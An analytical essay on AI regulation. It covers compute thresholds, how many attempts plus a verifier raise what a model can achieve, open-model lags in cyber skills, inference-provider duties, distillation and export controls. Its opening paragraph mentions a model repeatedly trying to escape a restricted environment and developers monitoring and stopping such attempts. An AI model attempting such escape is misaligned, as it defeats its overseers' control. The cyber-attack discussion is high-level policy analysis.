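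The risk of losing control of a model depends partly on what the model tends to do, which sampling doesn't change in any simple way. Repeated attempts matter if a model tries to escape a restricted environment, because it can often check whether an attempt worked. However, developers can monitor those attempts and stop the model after the first few.

### One problem and a million problems

Scale matters as well as task type. If a model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, generating one token takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, at about two FLOP per parameter. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 such answers take about 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

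The price in the table below is the $0.50 per million tokens that Acharya and colleagues paid for Claude Haiku 5.5. The times use figures from *My picture of the present in AI*, which puts an Nvidia H100 chip at 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second and assumes that training uses 40% of this capacity:

| Problems, with 10,000 attempts each | Compute | Price of the tokens | Time on one H100 |
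|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | $50 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | $50,000 | 3 months |
| 1,000,000 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | $50 million | 240 years |

Real times would be longer, because generating text usually uses less of a chip's capacity than training does, and long answers add memory traffic. Checking the answers to a million problems would also take 10,000 processors about 12 days, assuming ten billion checks at one second each.

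The compute for one problem is trivial, but for a million problems it is more than half of the EU's threshold and probably more than the model's training took. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A company that wants better answers to millions of different questions has good reason to train a better model, because the training only has to be done once. Someone with a single valuable target, such as one particular system to break into, does not have that reason. If the model is capable of finding a way in at all, two hours on one chip is enough, and a regulator looking for large computations would not notice it.

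### How much compute the Claude models took

A disclosure by Anthropic raised a separate doubt about the thresholds. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

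In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos, based on what 300 megawatts of chips could do in three months. Nesov suggested that several of the Opus models used less than 10^26.

Anthropic had released a similar figure before. According to a note by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, the company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger, but according to McCandlish, most of those it released in 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP.

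Under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs is not a frontier model. Anthropic has duties as a developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover most of this year's Claude releases, which Anthropic says fall below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside regulation. He said that Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point and had recommended 10^25 since June.

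### Sacks's objection to a lower threshold

Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as covered, with Meta as a possible fifth.

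In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded on X with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, he added that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

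Sacks has a good case against using 10^25 FLOP as the only test. At the H100 speed used above, a training run of that size takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or $7 million at $2 an hour, which many startups could raise. The financial condition in Anthropic's framework addresses most of this objection, because a startup with modest revenue and spending would be exempt whatever it trained. A company spokesperson said that the bill represents the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Sacks's "eventually" may still prove right if many more companies grow past $500 million.

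McCandlish's disclosure makes the comparison with 10^27 less convincing. That figure may describe the very largest models, but a threshold near it would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. McCandlish also has an interest in the debate, though it seems to run against his proposal. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so lowering the threshold would probably bring in more of its models than of theirs.

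The bill's wording is not final. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the text after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Training efficiency and verified sampling

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which make the model itself stronger, so his figures are not evidence that small models now match large ones by sampling. A stronger model does better on its first attempt, including at tasks that nobody can check automatically. Verified sampling doesn't change the model, and it helps only while a user pays for the attempts and can select among them.

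Regulators can respond to more efficient training by lowering the compute threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 10^25 two years later, and regular reviews could keep the threshold up to date. Lowering the threshold is much less effective against gains from sampling at inference. To cover a model that gains the equivalent of 100 times more training compute this way, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 100, and it would then include a great many models that nobody samples so heavily.

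Verification helps make training efficient, since reinforcement learning often relies on automatically checked answers. Comparing models on a single attempt, without a verifier, would show how much of an improvement comes from the model itself.

### Counting inference or measuring loss

One response is to count inference compute toward the threshold. Ord objects that a threshold is supposed to identify dangerous models, but under this one the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, depending on how each used it. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. This would be easier to apply, but regulators would have to decide which models qualify, and almost all new reasoning models might.

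In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. They would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns that it does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss also does not measure what a user can achieve with ten thousand attempts and a verifier.

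### Rules for large developers

A rule based on revenue or spending doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill circulated in the summer of 2026, defines large frontier developers as those with over $500 million in revenue, according to Haug Partners. Such a rule can also cover a company's smaller models. Under Anthropic's framework, a covered developer's twice-yearly risk reports would describe every model it offers to outsiders, including those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

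Training-compute thresholds may miss a dangerous model from a small company. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. Rules for developers also do not directly restrain a user who downloads a model and supplies the verifier.

### Testing models with many attempts

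Regulators could also test what models can do. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than a compute threshold. The Center for American Progress describes a voluntary federal framework, completed in August 2026 but not published, for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones.

A test that gives a model one attempt, or even a hundred, can badly underestimate what a patient user could do with the model. If a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The test needs a good verifier and a budget at least as large as a likely attacker's.

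Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 attempts at a task. The chance of at least one success is below one half only if the model's success rate per attempt is below about 0.007%. An evaluator who sees no successes in n attempts can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an even chance of success at that confidence level takes about 43,000 failed attempts, more than four times as many as the attacker makes. At the prices used above, this costs about $215 per task. It would cost far more for an expensive model or an agent that works for hours, so evaluators would have to estimate the risk from fewer attempts.

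Testing models with large sample budgets doesn't work the same way for biological risks, where evaluators have no quick verifier either and must rely on expert judgement. Results also go out of date even when the model doesn't change, because users find better prompts, tools and verifiers after its release. Tests of a finished model come too late to influence the decision to train it, which is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as an early filter and test with large sample budgets later.

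### Duties on inference providers

Most people who want to run a model at scale rent computers or pay for an online service, so the law could place duties on the companies that provide them. Ansari examined twenty ways to govern inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them, though it may not be reliable enough for regulation. These assessments are one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty measures and gave five of them the same rating.

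Rules for training, such as identity checks, don't transfer easily to inference. A provider already knows a customer that rents thousands of chips for months, but inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. A provider might notice someone asking the same question 10,000 times, but software companies do this legitimately to fix bugs. An attacker could also spread the requests across many accounts. Closer monitoring would mean examining what ordinary users ask, which would intrude on their privacy.

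Ansari judges that the available measures work only if the provider cooperates and the user has low or moderate technical ability, and that none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, though controls on the surrounding platform may remain. These ratings apply to commercial services, not to models on people's own computers.

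Duties on compute providers would leave a large gap for verified sampling. They could make it harder to attack thousands of targets, which takes a lot of rented compute, but they would do little to stop someone who spends two hours on a single problem with a downloaded model and their own chip.

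## How capability spreads when verifiers are available

Someone running a downloaded model on one chip can use an ability only once a downloadable model has it, so how fast an ability spreads depends partly on how soon those models acquire it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how falling training costs drive this process. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the same money buys a better model each year. Training a model to classify images from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

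Cheaper training has two effects. More people can afford a model with a given ability (the *access effect*), and the developers who spend the most get a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). In Pilz and colleagues' example, a large developer reaches a new ability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual does too. By then, the large developer has newer abilities that the others lack.

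The example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, but the largest developers have increased theirs fastest, which widens their lead. Publishing a model's parameters narrows that lead, because everyone gets the ability without paying for training.

A frontier model's lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better model can improve on them very little and weaker models can catch up.

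### How a verifier changes the two effects

A verifier strengthens the access effect, because a model that is usually wrong may be good enough for someone who can check its answers. It also puts a ceiling on each problem, since a proof that Lean accepts is equally valid whichever model wrote it. But frontier developers can use the same verifier. Suppose a weak and a strong model each try two problems, with a perfect verifier to pick out a correct answer:

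| Chance of a correct answer | Weak model, 1 attempt | Strong model, 1 attempt | Weak model, 500 attempts | Strong model, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem | 1% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Hard problem | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.05% | 99% |

With the verifier, the gap between the weak and strong models falls from 49 percentage points to less than one on the ordinary problem, but grows from one point to 99 on the hard problem. The verifier lets the weak model catch up on problems within its reach and gives the strong model a larger lead on harder ones. The pattern is similar in theorem proving, where small provers do well on high-school problems while frontier models produce new mathematics.

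Developers can also use a verifier in training, so the model keeps what it gained from extra attempts. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that looked many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search's choices and repeated the process with the improved model. The rules of Go served as the verifier because they determine who won. Each round requires running the model a huge number of times, so this method favours developers with many chips.

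Retrying costs users money too. Ord notes that heavy use of inference lets richer users buy better answers. It also makes a stolen or downloaded model less valuable, because whoever has the model must still pay to run it.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on an index of many benchmarks and measured the lag from the most recent date when that date's leading model was not significantly better. The lag was six months if the open model had to score higher than the earlier model.

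The true lag may be longer, because companies don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release,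 but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) later estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber benchmarks. The frontier has moved again since then. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network.

The latest measurement for consumer hardware dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a chip can hold a compressed model of up to about 40 billion parameters. The lag was about six months on an index of benchmarks and about twelve in a public ranking based on which answers people preferred. Developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the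 lag in ordinary use may be longer. The 40-billion-parameter limit assumed 8,000 tokens of text, and reasoning models often write more, which leaves less memory for the model itself.

| Models compared with the frontier | Date of measurement | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models, cyber (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open models, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
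| Models that fit on one gaming chip (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

### What the lags leave out

None of these figures shows what a user could achieve with many attempts and a verifier. AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task but reported the average success rate, which doesn't rise with more attempts. Epoch AI's figures combine ordinary benchmark scores, which also usually measure a typical attempt.

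Single-attempt benchmark scores make an ability seem to arrive later than it does for anyone with a verifier. Suppose that open models' success rate on some task rises from 1% to 80% over a year. The benchmark would show that they could do the task reliably only at the end of that year, but a user with a verifier who could make 300 attempts already had a 95% chance of getting at least one correct answer at the beginning.

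How repeated attempts affect the lag between open and frontier models depends on how many attempts each user makes. If open models follow the same path as frontier models six months later, users who each make 300 attempts are still six months apart. But if the open-model user makes 300 attempts and the frontier user makes one, the actual lag is shorter than the measured one, and the open-model user may be ahead.

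Giving a weaker model more attempts is realistic because it can cost much less to run. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs help only if some of them succeed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

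Frontier models also do better when allowed more tokens. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of cyber tasks a model could handle, in human working time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens.

### Who can check an answer

Fields differ in who has access to a verifier and how much each check costs:

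| Field | Verifier | Who has it | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Anyone | Usually seconds of computing |
| Open-source software | The program and its public tests | Anyone | Seconds or minutes of computing |
| A company's own software | Private tests | The company | Seconds or minutes of computing |
| Biology and chemistry | Laboratory experiments | People with equipment and training | Often weeks of work, plus materials |
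| Law, medicine and policy | Expert judgement | Experts and their clients | Hours of paid time |

Free verifiers spread capability most widely because anyone with a suitable model can use them. Private tests mostly help their owner. A company with good tests for its own software can use a cheap model where a competitor without them needs a better one. This advantage can be large, as the comparison between DeepSWE's tests and model-written tests showed. Established companies have had years to build up their tests, so they may gain more from cheap models than newcomers do.

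When each check is expensive, the price of the model hardly matters. If an experiment costs $1,000, a correct answer costs about $20,000 with a weak model that is right 5% of the time, even if its proposals are free, and about $1,250 with a strong model that is right 80% of the time. Governments can also restrict the physical work. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders, which could still prevent harm when the relevant knowledge is widely available.

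Expert judgement is costly too, and an expert who reads hundreds of proposals from a weak model may accept a convincing mistake.

### One success or no failures

Someone who can make 500 attempts, and sees at once when one works, can rely on a model that succeeds only 1% of the time. With only one attempt, they would need a model that is usually right the first time. A doctor choosing a treatment usually has only one attempt, because a wrong choice may do lasting harm. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system can often make many, since most failures have little consequence and success is easy to recognise.

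The defender has to stop every attempt. If the attempts are independent, a 90% chance of stopping all 500 requires about a 99.98% chance of stopping each one. But the defender can repair the flaw that the attempts depend on, which reduces their success rate to zero, or limit the number of attempts by detecting them. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the attacker locked out, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about a third. If the chance of lockout is 10%, it falls to about 9%. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its results may overstate what a persistent attacker could do against a well-defended network.

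Defenders can also retry easily when they search their own software for flaws and test repairs in private. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But defenders can't experiment as freely on live systems, because even one mistake can do harm, such as when an automatic defence wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers.

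Users are also exposed until they install a repair. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for six releases of Firefox before the repairs reached users, at about $1,000 each. In Anthropic's tests in the spring, Mythos had outperformed its predecessors at writing Firefox exploits. The two results suggest that some of this ability has reached open models, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos, because the tests used different tasks.

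### Attacks with cheap models

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with access to companies' models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that these tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. One would expect these advantages from tools that can retry at low cost and get quick feedback.

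None of the weaknesses was new, and the agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect because they generated so much activity, although future ones may be stealthier.

The NCSC's findings are good evidence that persistence can work against neglected systems without a new kind of attack, but they are weaker evidence about small models. Martin does not say how many attacks there were, or separate those that used open models from those that used resold access, which may have included frontier models. The timing is also uncertain. Three weeks earlier, according to Martin, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found.

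People disagree about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this claim overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also expects attackers to benefit more in the short term.

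### Distillation

Small models also improve through *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Unlike verified sampling, this requires access to the stronger model or its answers. But it can improve the small model's first attempts, even on tasks that nobody can check automatically. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model scored 62%.

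Distillation and verified sampling work well together. For example, Pythagoras-Prover was trained on proofs that a larger model wrote and Lean filtered. But distillation mostly passes on what a stronger model can already do, so models trained this way tend to stay behind. Verified sampling can produce an answer that no stronger model has given, but only if the weak model sometimes finds it.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to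 Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026).

Sources also disagree about how much distillation explains the short lag. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the US official is right, blocking access to American models' outputs would lengthen the lag of future open models. It would not stop people from repeatedly sampling models that are already public.

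### What export controls can still affect

Chip controls mainly limit large computations. They can slow the training of the next open models and make it harder to draw many samples for each of thousands of problems at once. They do little to stop someone working on a single problem, who needs only one chip.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so export controls have to apply at points where someone still has control. Protecting unpublished weights from theft remains useful, especially for models whose abilities no open model can reproduce. American controls also have little effect on weights published by Chinese companies, which produce most of the leading open models.

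Controls on cloud access can cover both a company's best models and the computers that customers rent. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

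Such controls can keep the strongest models away from some users and make large-scale distillation harder. But Ansari cites research arguing that restricting access to open models without controlling hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that governments no longer believe they can restrict powerful cyber abilities to well-meaning users. The lag between closed and open models is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems, which is why AISI describes it as preparation time. Where attackers can easily check their results, defenders may have less time than the average scores suggest, because an open model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts may already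 be good enough.
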